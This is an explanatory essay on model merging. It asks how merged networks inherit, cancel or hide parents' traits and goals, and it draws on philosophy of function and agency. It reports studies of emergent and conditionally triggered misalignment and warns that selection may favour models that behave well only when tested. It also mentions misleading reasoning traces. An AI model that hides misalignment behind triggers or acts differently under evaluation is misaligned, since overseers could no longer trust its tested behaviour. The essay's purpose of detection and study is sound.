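Adding or subtracting the sycophancy direction changed general knowledge scores by less than 0.2 points. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller in other tests, which measured how often the model agreed with a user's stated opinions, so an investigator who used only the first sycophancy test would have thought the trait nearly gone. Subtracting the direction lowered Llama's score from 95.25 to 92.09 on questions about language research, from 91.16 to 88.24 on philosophy and from 83.48 to 75.31 on politics.

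Cancelling one trait can also weaken others. In Llama, subtracting the direction for hallucination (making things up) lowered sycophancy from 92.06 to 50.57. A merge might therefore lose one of A's behaviours even if nothing in B's training opposed it.

Merging can also weaken a trait that the parents share. Nadaf added together four adapters, each trained on bad data from a different domain, and measured how much the sum raised the probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers. Three of the four adapters raised it more when used alone. When Zhou and Rodolà merged pairs of misaligned adapters, the merged models kept most of the shared behaviour, but these merges were weighted averages of two adapters, not sums of four.

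A low score for a trait can also be a sign of general damage. Perin and colleagues tried the method from *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* to reduce hallucination in Llama. The hallucination score fell from 97.53 to 3.26, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77.10% to 0.30%. Evaluators therefore need to test unrelated abilities before concluding that a merged model has lost one specific behaviour.

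Knowing where a trait is stored makes it easier to judge whether merging has weakened it. Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* traced sycophancy to the dominant directions of a single weight matrix in ten of eleven open models. Compressing the main direction reduced sycophancy, and amplifying that direction increased it. When such a model is merged, an investigator could compare that matrix in the parent and the merged model.

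### How TIES resolves sign conflicts

*Personality Vector* used TIES when adding several traits at once. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed this merge rule to stop the parents' changes from cancelling each other. TIES first discards small changes, typically keeping only the largest 20% in each task vector. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those whose sign matches the total. For example, if three parents change a weight by +3, +1 and −3.5, the total is +0.5, so TIES averages the two positive changes to get +2 and discards the third parent's change, even though it was the largest.

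When two parents change a weight in opposite directions, the merge keeps the larger change and discards the other, even if they are nearly equal in size. Changes of 3 and −2.9 give a merged change of 3, while changes of 3 and −3.1 give −3.1. In an exact tie, such as the 3 and −3 in the opening example, the total is zero and the weight keeps its base value. A simplified two-parent version in *SimMerge* (2026) instead keeps the first parent's value in a tie. The result then depends on the order of the parents, so the record of a merge should include that order and the exact version of the rule.

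In TIES, size alone thus determines which parent's change survives at each weight, regardless of whether the change helps the network refuse dangerous requests or comply with them. Longer training may also give a parent an advantage, if it produces larger changes.

Merging can keep some of a parent's weight changes without preserving the circuit that depends on them. If a circuit in A depends on ten weights, TIES might keep A's changes to six of them and B's changes to the other four. The resulting combination may not perform the function those weights had in either parent.

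TIES does well on standard benchmarks. When Yadav and colleagues merged versions of the text model T5-Large that they had fine-tuned for different tasks, the merged model averaged 76.9 with TIES and 73.3 with plain task arithmetic. But in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments with misaligned adapters, TIES was among the merging rules that weakened the misaligned behaviour most. At a partner's mixing weight of 0.1, discarding small changes without resolving sign conflicts kept 76% of the broad misalignment in Qwen and 82% of the narrow harm. TIES kept 48% and 66%, which suggests that resolving sign conflicts causes much of the loss. Zhou and Rodolà did not test whether merging had removed the lost behaviour or only hidden it.

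### Two opposed functions, both unfulfilled

Cancelled behaviours create a problem for historical accounts. In the earlier example of merging an agent trained to pay low prices with one trained to pay high prices, the merged agent might ignore price and choose by quality.

Historical accounts allow a part to have a function that it can't perform. They may therefore imply that this merge has two functions, lowering prices and raising them, and fulfils neither. A merged network that shops sensibly would then be malfunctioning in two ways, and repairing either fault would make the other worse. This conclusion is odd, because the network may have no broken parts.

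A defender can reply that a function must belong to an identifiable part, so if the merged network no longer contains the price-lowering circuit, no part of it is failing to lower prices.

A missing part can be a defect, even though nothing is there to malfunction, when comparable individuals have that part. A child born without kidneys lacks something a child should have, judging by other humans, nearly all of whom have kidneys. A merge of opposed agents has no comparable group to set the standard, since one parent lowers prices and the other raises them. When merging removes a structure from such agents, its absence therefore does not seem to be a defect.

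If the structure survives merging, the reply doesn't remove either function. An investigator can't avoid this by saying that a circuit is no longer the same circuit once it stops doing its job, because then no circuit could ever malfunction. The investigator has to judge whether it is still the same circuit by its origin and construction.

If both circuits survive and cancel each other out, whether either has malfunctioned depends on how we describe its function. The biceps bends the arm and the triceps straightens it. When they pull equally hard, the arm stays still, but both muscles are working. Similarly, A's circuit may still push the merge towards cheap items while B's pushes it towards expensive ones. Each then does what training most directly favoured and fails only at the more distant effect on the price, so the merge may contain two opposed functions without a fault.

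Goals belong to the whole system. If a merged network doesn't direct its purchases at low prices, low prices aren't its goal, even if one of its circuits has the function of lowering the prices it pays.

### Malfunctioning and vestigial organs

A surviving circuit that does nothing might be malfunctioning, or it might be vestigial. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the human appendix as an example of a vestigial trait, which evolved because it housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors digest cellulose. Humans no longer need to digest cellulose. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, but it would be strange to say the same of a healthy appendix because it doesn't help with digesting cellulose.

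Some historical theories of function require recent selection. Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection in the origin and maintenance of complex function*, distinguish positive selection, which spreads a useful trait, from purifying selection, which removes harmful changes to it. They call a trait that is no longer under selection a "relic". They also hold that a thing has no function once it stops having any effect. This must apply to kinds of organ, such as hearts in general, because a single stopped heart still has a function. For a circuit that came from A, the kind presumably includes the same circuit in A, where it still works.

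In *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, Schwartz points out that a trait with an obvious function may not have been recently selected for it. The trait may have had no recent rivals, or selection may have maintained it for a different effect. Schwartz proposes basing function on continuing usefulness instead of recent selection.

The flaw is especially serious for merges. A merge's weights are normally fixed while it is in use, so nothing is selecting any of its circuits. If a circuit became vestigial as soon as selection stopped, every circuit in the merge would be vestigial, including those that work perfectly. If A's fine-tuning counts as recent selection, none of the circuits it shaped would be vestigial. Either way, the requirement doesn't distinguish broken circuits from vestigial ones.

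Usefulness is a better guide. Suppose a circuit in A corrected arithmetic mistakes made by another circuit, and the merged network no longer makes those mistakes because of B's contribution. The correcting circuit is intact but has nothing to correct, so it resembles the appendix. If the mistakes continue but the circuit no longer corrects them, it is malfunctioning. To tell these cases apart, an investigator can introduce a mistake into the network's internal activity and see whether the circuit corrects it.

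### Checks that separate absence from suppression

These verdicts depend on which of the four situations holds, so an investigator must be able to tell them apart. Subtracting the partner B's task vector is the obvious check, but it can mislead. In the opening example, (0, 3) − (−3, 2) = (3, 1), which is A's whole task vector. A's behaviour would return even though the merge contained no trace of the change behind it, because the investigator would have used B's weights to put that change back.

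When a behaviour of model A is missing from a weighted average of A and B, replacing B with the base model at the same weight can show whether B contributed to the loss. If the behaviour returns, B's changes helped remove it; otherwise, weakening A's changes was enough to remove it.

To learn what the merged model contains, the investigator should block the activity of B's circuits while the model runs, without changing its weights. If the dose warnings return, A's circuit was present but outweighed. If they don't, A's circuit may be missing, damaged or inactive until triggered.

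A related check is to push the model towards the behaviour from outside. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove an internal pattern that carries misalignment, then added the pattern back to the model's activity in increasing amounts. The edited model needed the same amount as the unedited one (0.15) to become misaligned, though a real removal should have raised that amount. A random pattern had no such effect. A prompt designed as a trigger also moved the edited model towards misaligned answers. The test covered one model and a kind of edit that turned out to be poorly targeted, so it isn't evidence that merging usually hides behaviours. But the method could work for merges, using as a control a merge in which the base model takes A's place. If the real merge needs a smaller amount of the pattern than the control, something from A's training remains.

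Varying the context is the best way to find a rare trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Less than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure training data. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

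These models were trained on mixed data, not merged. Joint training can teach a network to behave differently in different contexts because it sees both kinds of example, while merging by formula does not teach this. But in Zhou and Rodolà's merges, broad misalignment usually faded before the narrow harm did, so a merge can still end up with a similar pattern. Investigators should therefore include prompts that copy the subject, format and style of each parent's training data.

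The last check is how fast the merge relearns the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour requires raising a weight by 3, and each training step raises it by 0.5. A network that retains nothing of A's change needs six steps, and one that retains a third of it needs four. The control merge is again the right comparison, because B's contribution could by itself speed up or slow down learning.

Differences in response length can distort relearning tests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) made models misaligned by fine-tuning, then found that a few examples of good behaviour seemed to restore them almost at once. This was largely an effect of differences in response length. With the lengths evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Retraining examples should therefore match the parent's original data in length, format and content. Otherwise, the test may measure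 how fast the model learns to write shorter answers.

The table gives the results to expect in each situation, and what they imply about the function of A's circuit on a historical account.

| What happened to A's circuit | Its function | B's circuits blocked | Prompts like A's training data | Relearning, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | None, so no malfunction | Behaviour still absent | Still absent | No faster |
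| Outweighed | Kept, and partly performed | Returns | Usually still absent | Probably faster |
| Needs a rare trigger | Kept, and performed when triggered | Usually still absent | Returns | Probably faster |
| Damaged | Kept, but malfunctioning | Absent or distorted | Absent or distorted | Probably faster, if little needs repair |

A behaviour that returns under one of the first two checks is good evidence that its structure survived. Continued absence is weaker evidence that the structure is gone, because the investigator may have blocked the wrong circuit or missed the trigger. A missing structure and a damaged one are the hardest to tell apart, because often they differ only in how fast the behaviour is relearned. Looking for a part of the circuit that still works helps in this case. If the merge's internal activity still changes the way A's did when a question mentions a dose, the warning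 circuit is probably damaged rather than gone.

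## Merges that are selected or trained further

Most of the merges discussed so far came from a single calculation, but developers usually make many candidate merges and keep the one that scores best. Many then train it further. Either step gives the merged network a history of its own, in addition to its parents' histories. To see what this history adds, an investigator can ask what varied, what the developers kept, and which effect they kept it for.

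### Soups that average everything and soups that choose

Wortsman and colleagues compared two kinds of model soup. A uniform soup averages every fine-tuned model. To make a greedy soup, they ranked the models by accuracy on held-out images, started with the best and tried adding each of the others in turn. They kept a model in the average if accuracy did not fall.

"Model soups" reports fine-tuning CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with different step sizes, training lengths and other settings. The greedy soup kept five of the 72 models.

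| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five sets of unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

With a larger image model, the greedy soup kept 14 of 58 models and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the single model that did best on the held-out images.

The uniform soup involved no selection, because no model could be excluded. In the greedy soup, the training settings varied, and the researchers selected models for their effect on held-out accuracy. They kept each model that didn't lower it, so a model that left accuracy unchanged would also be kept, even though it contributed nothing to accuracy.

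The greedy soup also handled unusual images, such as sketches, better than the best single model did, but the uniform soup did slightly better still. The extra robustness therefore seems to come from averaging rather than from selection, and choosing models by ordinary accuracy may even have reduced it a little.

### Searching for a recipe

Some developers use an algorithm to search for the merge recipe. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes work at the company Sakana AI to build a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. The researchers merged a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all descended from the same base. Each recipe consisted of six numbers, two for each parent model. One set how strongly that parent's weight changes counted, and the other set what share of them to keep.

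The search algorithm proposed a batch of recipes, ranked the resulting merges by score, and moved its next proposals towards the recipes that scored better. It ran 1,000 trials. The score was the share of 1,069 problems that a merge answered correctly with its reasoning in Japanese.

On 250 other problems, the winning merge scored 52.0%, while its parents scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%. The same merge rule with standard settings scored 35.2%, so most of the gain over the best parent came from the search. Fine-tuning a parent on the 1,069 problems produced a score of at most 43.2%.

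The search varied only the six numbers and did not train the parents, so the merge's knowledge of Japanese and mathematics still came from earlier training. Abilities that the search did not select for also changed. The merge averaged 70.5 on nine tests of Japanese, up from the Japanese parent's 66.1, but its score on one of them, which tests the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 65.7, down from the parent's 72.1.

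### Selection of a merge and selection for a property

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained side effects like these with a child's toy, a tube of balls divided by layers whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When the child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. There was selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small, because colour made no difference to which balls fell through.

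In the same way, the Japanese search selected for solving mathematics problems in Japanese. The model it selected was also worse at comparing sentences, but that weakness doesn't explain why the merge won.

The distinction between selecting for a disposition and selecting a merge that happens to have it is harder to apply when the disposition might have improved the score. Suppose developers make many merges of the thrifty shopping agent and the record-keeping one, and keep the merge with the most accurate records. This merge also takes over the household's shopping. If the test used live purchases, taking over could have improved the records, so the habit may have been selected for. If the test used a fixed pile of receipts, taking over couldn't have affected the score, and the merge has the habit because the mixing weights that produce good records also produce it. With a live test, developers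 could block the habit in the finished merge and run the test again. A lower score would suggest that the habit helped the merge win.

Choosing a merge by its results on safety tests raises a similar problem, because a merge that refuses every dangerous request gets the same score as one that refuses only when a request looks like a test. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that developers who repeatedly adjust training in response to such tests may give a model a new drive to behave well in evaluations. Choosing among finished merges can't create this drive, but it can favour a merge that already has it.

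### What six bits can settle

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 64 recipes supplies at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. It supplies less if some recipes were clearly more likely to be chosen from the start, and part of the choice may be due to luck in the scoring.

This limits how precisely the choice can specify a goal. Suppose possible shopping goals differ in 20 independent yes-or-no respects, such as whether delivery charges count as part of the price, which gives about a million possible goals. If all were equally likely beforehand, six bits would still leave about 16,000.

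The limit also applies when the possibilities are not equally likely. If a randomly chosen recipe has probability q of producing some disposition, the probability that any of the 64 merges has it is at most 64q:

P(the chosen merge has the disposition) ≤ 64q

For a disposition that one recipe in a million would produce, this is at most 0.0064%. So if the chosen merge has a detailed and unusual goal, the detail is very unlikely to have come from the choice among recipes. The parents' training had probably already made that goal fairly common among the candidates.

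The six-bit limit applies to how much detail selection can add, not to how harmful the result might be. If half of the candidates help users build weapons and half refuse, a single bit of information determines which kind the developers release.

An evolutionary search can supply more information than a single choice from a fixed set of recipes, because each batch of recipes depends on earlier scores. But the Japanese merge's recipe had only six numbers. If differences smaller than a hundredth of each number's range don't matter, there are 100⁶ distinct recipes, so the search determined at most about 40 bits of information. The greedy soup's selection determined at most 72 bits, since each of the 72 models was either in or out. The parents' training, by comparison, set billions of weights. Crisostomi presents a method that reduces the computation needed to evaluate evolutionary merges by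 up to a factor of 50, but testing 3,200 recipes instead of 64 adds only 5.6 bits.

### A function for a part, but perhaps no goal for the whole

Selection among merges can give a part a function that it had in neither parent. Suppose developers try 64 scaling numbers for the merge whose warning unit was silent in both parents, and keep the version at 0.9 over the others because it warns users. On Garson's account, this selection gives the unit the function of producing warnings.

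Selecting one of the 64 merges gives no new function to a grammar circuit that works equally well in all of them, because the circuit can't be the reason that merge was chosen. The circuit keeps whatever function it got from earlier training.

On Butlin's account, selection can produce goals only if choices affect the situations that follow. A search over recipes is like choosing among slot machines, because no choice changes what comes next. The Japanese mathematics problems were also separate questions, so answering one had no effect on the next. Selecting a merge this way therefore doesn't give it a goal, though it may have inherited one from a parent.

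Choosing merges by their scores on agent tasks is a less clear case. In these tasks, a merge's early actions affect what it faces later, and the score covers the whole task. Butlin accepts that an agent can result from Monte Carlo control, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Over many episodes, the system averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation, then prefers actions with higher averages. Choosing a merge by its total score is similar but much cruder, because it does not credit particular actions. If agency comes in degrees, as Butlin holds, a choice that provides six bits of information could contribute only a trace of a goal.

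### Repeated rounds of training and merging

Some methods alternate merging with reinforcement learning. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) started each round with two copies of the same language model. They trained both copies using the same reward model of human preferences and varied only the order of the prompts. They then merged the copies by applying SLERP to their task vectors. The next round started 30% of the way from the old starting weights to the merge, which kept the model from drifting too far and forgetting what it had learned in pretraining.

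The experiment consisted of five rounds on the Gemma 7B model. In side-by-side comparisons with the second version of Mistral 7B, the model's average preference score was 0.23 after one round, 0.26 after three and 0.24 after five, on a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better". Most of the benefit therefore came early.

The merging step in *WARP* gives both copies equal shares regardless of which earned more reward, so the selection comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever raised the reward. Every round after the first starts from weights that came partly from a merge, so reinforcement learning acts on the combination. Each line of training lasted 33,000 steps, and only the last 5,000 (15%) went into a merge that received no further training. Since both copies were also trained on the same reward, it makes sense to treat the result as having a single history.

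A merge can also influence later training without contributing its weights. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) merged the earlier checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run and used the result as a teacher for the next stage. This teacher was more stable than the latest checkpoint and performed better.

### Training after the last merge

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a current example of training after a merge. The developers of this family of open models trained five experts by reinforcement learning for their largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. The experts specialised in search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance. The merge kept much of what they had learned:

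| Test | Before the experts' training | Relevant expert | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (no dedicated expert) | 37.8 | not reported | 46.1 |

The gain on the last test, Terminal-Bench, may not have come from merging. The office-work expert had already learned to run code and commands, so it might have shown a gain on its own.

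The developers then tested the merge for remaining weaknesses, such as unfamiliar formats for agent tasks, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of good behaviour. This took 8.6 days, longer than the 4.7 days of reinforcement learning, but used only 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the number the model had seen before the experts' training.

On Butlin's account, this last stage can't give the model a goal, because it trains the model to match examples. If the model has goals, they come from the experts. The stage could even weaken those goals. As imitation explains more of the model's outputs and learning from reward explains less, the model should gradually become less of an agent, even if it gets better at its tasks.

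Other developers follow a merge with on-policy distillation, in which the merged model generates answers and a teacher model scores them piece by piece. According to *ACLArena*, the developers of Rio 3.5 Open merged two large models and then used this method with a stronger teacher. The teacher's training then also belongs in the model's training history, although none of the teacher's weights went into the merge.

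Whether distillation can give a model goals depends on the feedback. The model's early words become part of its later input, which satisfies one of Butlin's conditions. If training matches each word to the teacher's preference separately, distillation is still close to imitation. But *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that the model MiMo-V2-Flash also received a reward for the final outcome. Such a reward would let training favour early steps because of what they made possible later.

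The simplest case is ordinary reinforcement learning after a merge. If developers reward a merged shopping agent for getting goods delivered quickly, and it learns to plan its purchases accordingly, fast delivery becomes the merged agent's own goal in Butlin's sense, and we can attribute that goal to it without tracing the goal to a parent model.

### When the parents' histories stop mattering

A new goal doesn't erase the old ones, so we need to know how much later training it takes before the parents' histories stop mattering. In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it recently. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings used for flying, but selection now maintains them for swimming, so swimming is their function.

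This recent-history view implies that training after a merge can change a part's function without removing the part. Suppose parent A's price-finding circuit works by comparing numbers. If training after the merge rewards only fast delivery, the network may start using the circuit to compare delivery times. The circuit's function is then to find fast deliveries, even though A's training built it to find prices.

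The number of later steps doesn't settle whether this has happened, because training affects different weights at very different rates. In a simple model of gradient descent, each step removes a fixed share k of the distance between a weight's current value and the value that the new training favours. After n steps, the share of the original distance that remains is:

(1 − k)ⁿ

If k is 1%, half of the distance is gone after 69 steps and 99% after 459. If k is 0.01%, about 96% of the distance remains after 459 steps. If the new data never involve the weight, k is zero and the weight permanently keeps the parents' value.

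A network's weights stop changing once training ends, so the recent-history view could define the recent period for each trait as the last stretch of training in which feedback would have changed the trait if the trait had worked differently. For delivery planning, that might be the final week. For a habit of giving medical advice that received no feedback in later training, it would still be the parent's fine-tuning.

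Reinforcement learning leaves many such gaps, because it can strengthen or weaken only what a model does during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many models probably finish training without trying some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. A merge's inherited dispositions could survive the same way if no later task brings them out.

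Even dispositions that do come up in later training can owe their success to the parents. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses an idealised model that chooses at random among several fixed ways of behaving, while training adjusts how often it chooses each. Write wᵢ for the share of the time it uses behaviour i, rᵢ for that behaviour's average reward, and R for the average reward overall. Training changes the preference for behaviour i at the rate:

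wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Behaviours that earn less than the best one die out. But when two behaviours earn the same maximum reward, the more common one grows faster.

Suppose a merged shopping agent uses a method from parent A 40% of the time and a method from parent B 20% of the time, and fails in the remaining 40%. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. By the time training has reduced failures to 1%, A's method accounts for about 88% of cases and B's for about 11%. The ratio between them has risen from 2:1 to 8:1, although both methods earned the same reward throughout. The agent now succeeds because of the training after the merge, but it mostly uses A's method because of the parents and the mixing weights. If the two methods would lead to different behaviour once the agent is in use, the parents' histories are still the evidence to consult.

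Experiments suggest that later training often works with behaviours a network already has, although a real network's set of behaviours isn't fixed. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compared merging experts, training one model on all their domains, and distilling several experts into one model. These methods improved the accuracy of single answers by making the model favour solutions that its base model could already reach, but they didn't measurably increase the range of problems it could solve.

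Reinforcement learning can sometimes enable a model to do tasks it could not do before. *K2-Horizon* reports that reinforcement learning raised its office-work expert's success rate on a single attempt from 73.3% to 89.3%, and reduced the share of tasks that the expert failed on all 32 attempts from 9.3% to 1.9%. Most of the improvement came from succeeding more reliably at tasks the expert could already do. If training after a merge has the same effect, the parents' records will be least useful for predicting how the merge handles the newly achievable tasks.

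## Checking the attribution against the merged network itself

Most of the attributions so far started from the parents' training records. An investigator can also start from the merged network and ignore where it came from. This is justified if a system's functions and goals depend only on its current structure, dispositions or surroundings, as present-state accounts claim. The merge of the thrifty shopping agent (parent A) and the record-keeping agent (parent B) is a useful case for comparing these accounts.

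### What a part does now

The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account of functions in 1975. On this account, if the shopping merge finds cheap goods partly because one circuit compares prices, comparing prices is that circuit's function, whether the circuit came from parent A or the base model, or arose by chance.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) argue in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* that selected effects theories are wrong to base functions on a history of selection. William Harvey discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have relied on knowing what natural selection had favoured. They also point out that selection often eliminates useful traits because slightly better ones exist, as when later eyes replaced early eyes that worked. Similarly, a merge that came second in a developer's search may contain a working warning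 circuit that nobody selected.

Their main objection is that natural selection does no physical work. It passively filters traits, so a trait must already do something useful before selection can favour it. This describes picking the best of 64 finished merges well, because the choice changes none of them, but it describes training less well, because gradient descent changes the weights and so helps to build the circuits it favours.

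The point about Harvey isn't decisive either. People could identify water long before they knew it was H₂O, and Harvey could likewise have identified the heart's function without knowing what made it the function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon's own proposal ties function to the work an organism does to keep itself from breaking down, such as producing heat to replace what its body loses. A network does no such work, so on their proposal neither a merged network nor its parents would have functions.

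Cummins's account of function does apply to merges, but a circuit can have a different function for each ability it helps explain. The circuit that compares prices might also help the merge spot fakes that are suspiciously cheap. The account also assigns functions only to parts of a system, so it isn't enough by itself to attribute a goal to the whole merge.

### Interpreting what the network does

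On Daniel Dennett's account, a whole system really has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a rational agent that has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this idea to programs that use a language model to plan and remember. One such program's starting description included planning a Valentine's Day party. On this account, the program wants to hold the party if its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to do so, and no particular circuit has to represent the party.

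On this account, the shopping merge wants low prices if that assumption predicts its choices well, including in shops it has never seen. But merging often damages abilities, so a merge that overpays might lack either the goal or the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. The score is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for full use:

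goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable with its abilities − random)

Suppose random choices save nothing, parent A saves £30 per basket, and the merge saves £12. Separate tests of how well the merge reads and adds up prices suggest it could save £15. The merge has lost much of A's skill, but its score of 12/15 = 0.8 means it still uses most of its remaining skill to save money. If it saved only £3, the score would be 0.2, and the goal of saving money would look weak.

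False beliefs can also hide a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges an agent's behaviour against both its internal beliefs and the facts. If the merged network misreads a £19 price as £9 and buys the item, it may still be trying to save money.

Even with these corrections, several goals can fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that runs towards cheese in a maze. It might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They also criticise a measure based on how well an agent's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is maximising some quantity. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random fits the cheese-seeking hypothesis as well as any other behaviour. They conclude that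 goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score reflects how well a chosen model fits the system.

The shopping merge has the same problem. "Pay the lowest price" and "pay the lowest price before delivery charges" predict the same purchases whenever delivery is free. An investigator can separate the two by charging for delivery. Finer distinctions will always remain, but many make no practical difference, so Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. A more serious limit is that the important differences may appear only in unfamiliar situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well behavioural data alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming that the agent relies on an internal model of the world.

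### Whether the network would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three icy squares. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Researchers can test the mouse's goal by swapping the probabilities of the cheese being on the left and right. If the mouse knows about the swap and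 starts choosing left, that is evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese.

A network with fixed weights may not be able to adapt like this. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. So the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. They also hold that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has stopped, while the training process is. Their definition doesn't mention ancestors, but applying it to a fixed network often requires looking at how the network was made.

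For a merge, we then have to ask which process counts. Suppose shops had always listed their cheapest goods at the bottom of the page. A's training would have produced an agent that scrolls down, and some of that difference would have reached the merge. B's training would have stayed the same because it rewarded only accurate records. The merge formula would have combined whatever weights it received. So A's training counts for low prices, and B's counts for accurate records. If the developers chose the mixing weights by testing, their search counts as well, because different test results would have led to a different merge.

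This works less well when the parents have opposed goals. One training process would adapt to keep prices low and the other to keep them high, so the definition doesn't give the merge a single goal. The number of agents also depends on how finely we describe the system. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates their rewards. A detailed description contains two agents with different objectives, and a coarser one contains a single agent. Two training runs might likewise count as two agents, or as one if we treat the company that ordered the runs and the merge as the agent.

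Many language models can adapt within a conversation without any change to their weights, so the definition can sometimes apply to the merge alone. An investigator could tell the shopping merge that one shop adds its "discounts" to the bill instead of subtracting them. If the merge starts avoiding discounted goods there, it has adapted without any training.

Kenton and colleagues also give a way to tell ends from means. Suppose the merge keeps careful records, which help it find low prices. An investigator could stop the records from affecting prices, then change what it takes to keep them accurate. If the merge adjusts its methods to keep the records accurate, it seems to value accuracy for its own sake. If it lets them become inaccurate, they were probably a means to low prices. The investigator could not learn this from either parent's training record, because neither parent was trained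 on both tasks.

### Reading goals from internal states

An investigator can also look inside the network. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) builds on a problem from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked how we could work out a man's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him. For a neural network, the relevant facts include its structure, weights, internal activity, inputs and outputs. Chalmers also lists its history, but the approach can be used without it.

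The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's goals and beliefs. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a particular queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers avoids having to decide whether AI systems have minds by using "goal" broadly enough that a thermostat set to 70 degrees has one.

Theories of what an internal state represents mostly rely on what information the state carries and how the system uses it. Explanations based on information often refer to the conditions in which the state evolved or was learned, which for a merged network means the training of its parent networks. Use is easier to study in the merged network itself, because researchers can change an internal state and see what the network does differently. For example, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found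 internal activity that showed which pieces were on which squares. When they changed this activity to represent a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

This is evidence of something like a belief about the board, but Chalmers notes that current methods don't obviously extend to goals. Suppose researchers find an active pattern for "low price" in the merged network. The network might want a low price, expect one or be trying to avoid one. All three are plausible when one parent learned to lower prices and the other to raise them. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes state their goals, but what they write can misrepresent how they reached an answer.

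Internal states may not determine what a goal is about, either. On a popular view in philosophy, a person on a planet where another liquid looks and behaves just like water would mean that liquid by "water". Similarly, two copies of the shopping merge might have goals about different things if one deals with real shops and the other with simulated ones. On present-state accounts, therefore, two networks are guaranteed to have the same goals only if they have the same weights and surroundings.

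### Goals that belong to a character

In the accounts so far, any goals belong to the network. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, suggests that they mostly belong to a character the network portrays. On this view, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's goals are a character's goals, as Hamlet's goals belong to Hamlet and not to the playwright or the actor.

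The view gives an explanation of emergent misalignment. People who insert security flaws into code without being asked are more likely than others to be malicious, so training a model on such code makes it more likely to portray a malicious Assistant.

Parents that share a base model start with the same range of characters from pretraining, and this determines much of what their merge can portray. If both parents' training favours a similar reckless character, merging should preserve it well, which fits Zhou and Rodolà's results from merging misaligned parents. If the parents favour different characters, the merge might portray one Assistant with a mixture of traits, or different Assistants in different situations. An investigator has to test the merge to find out which.

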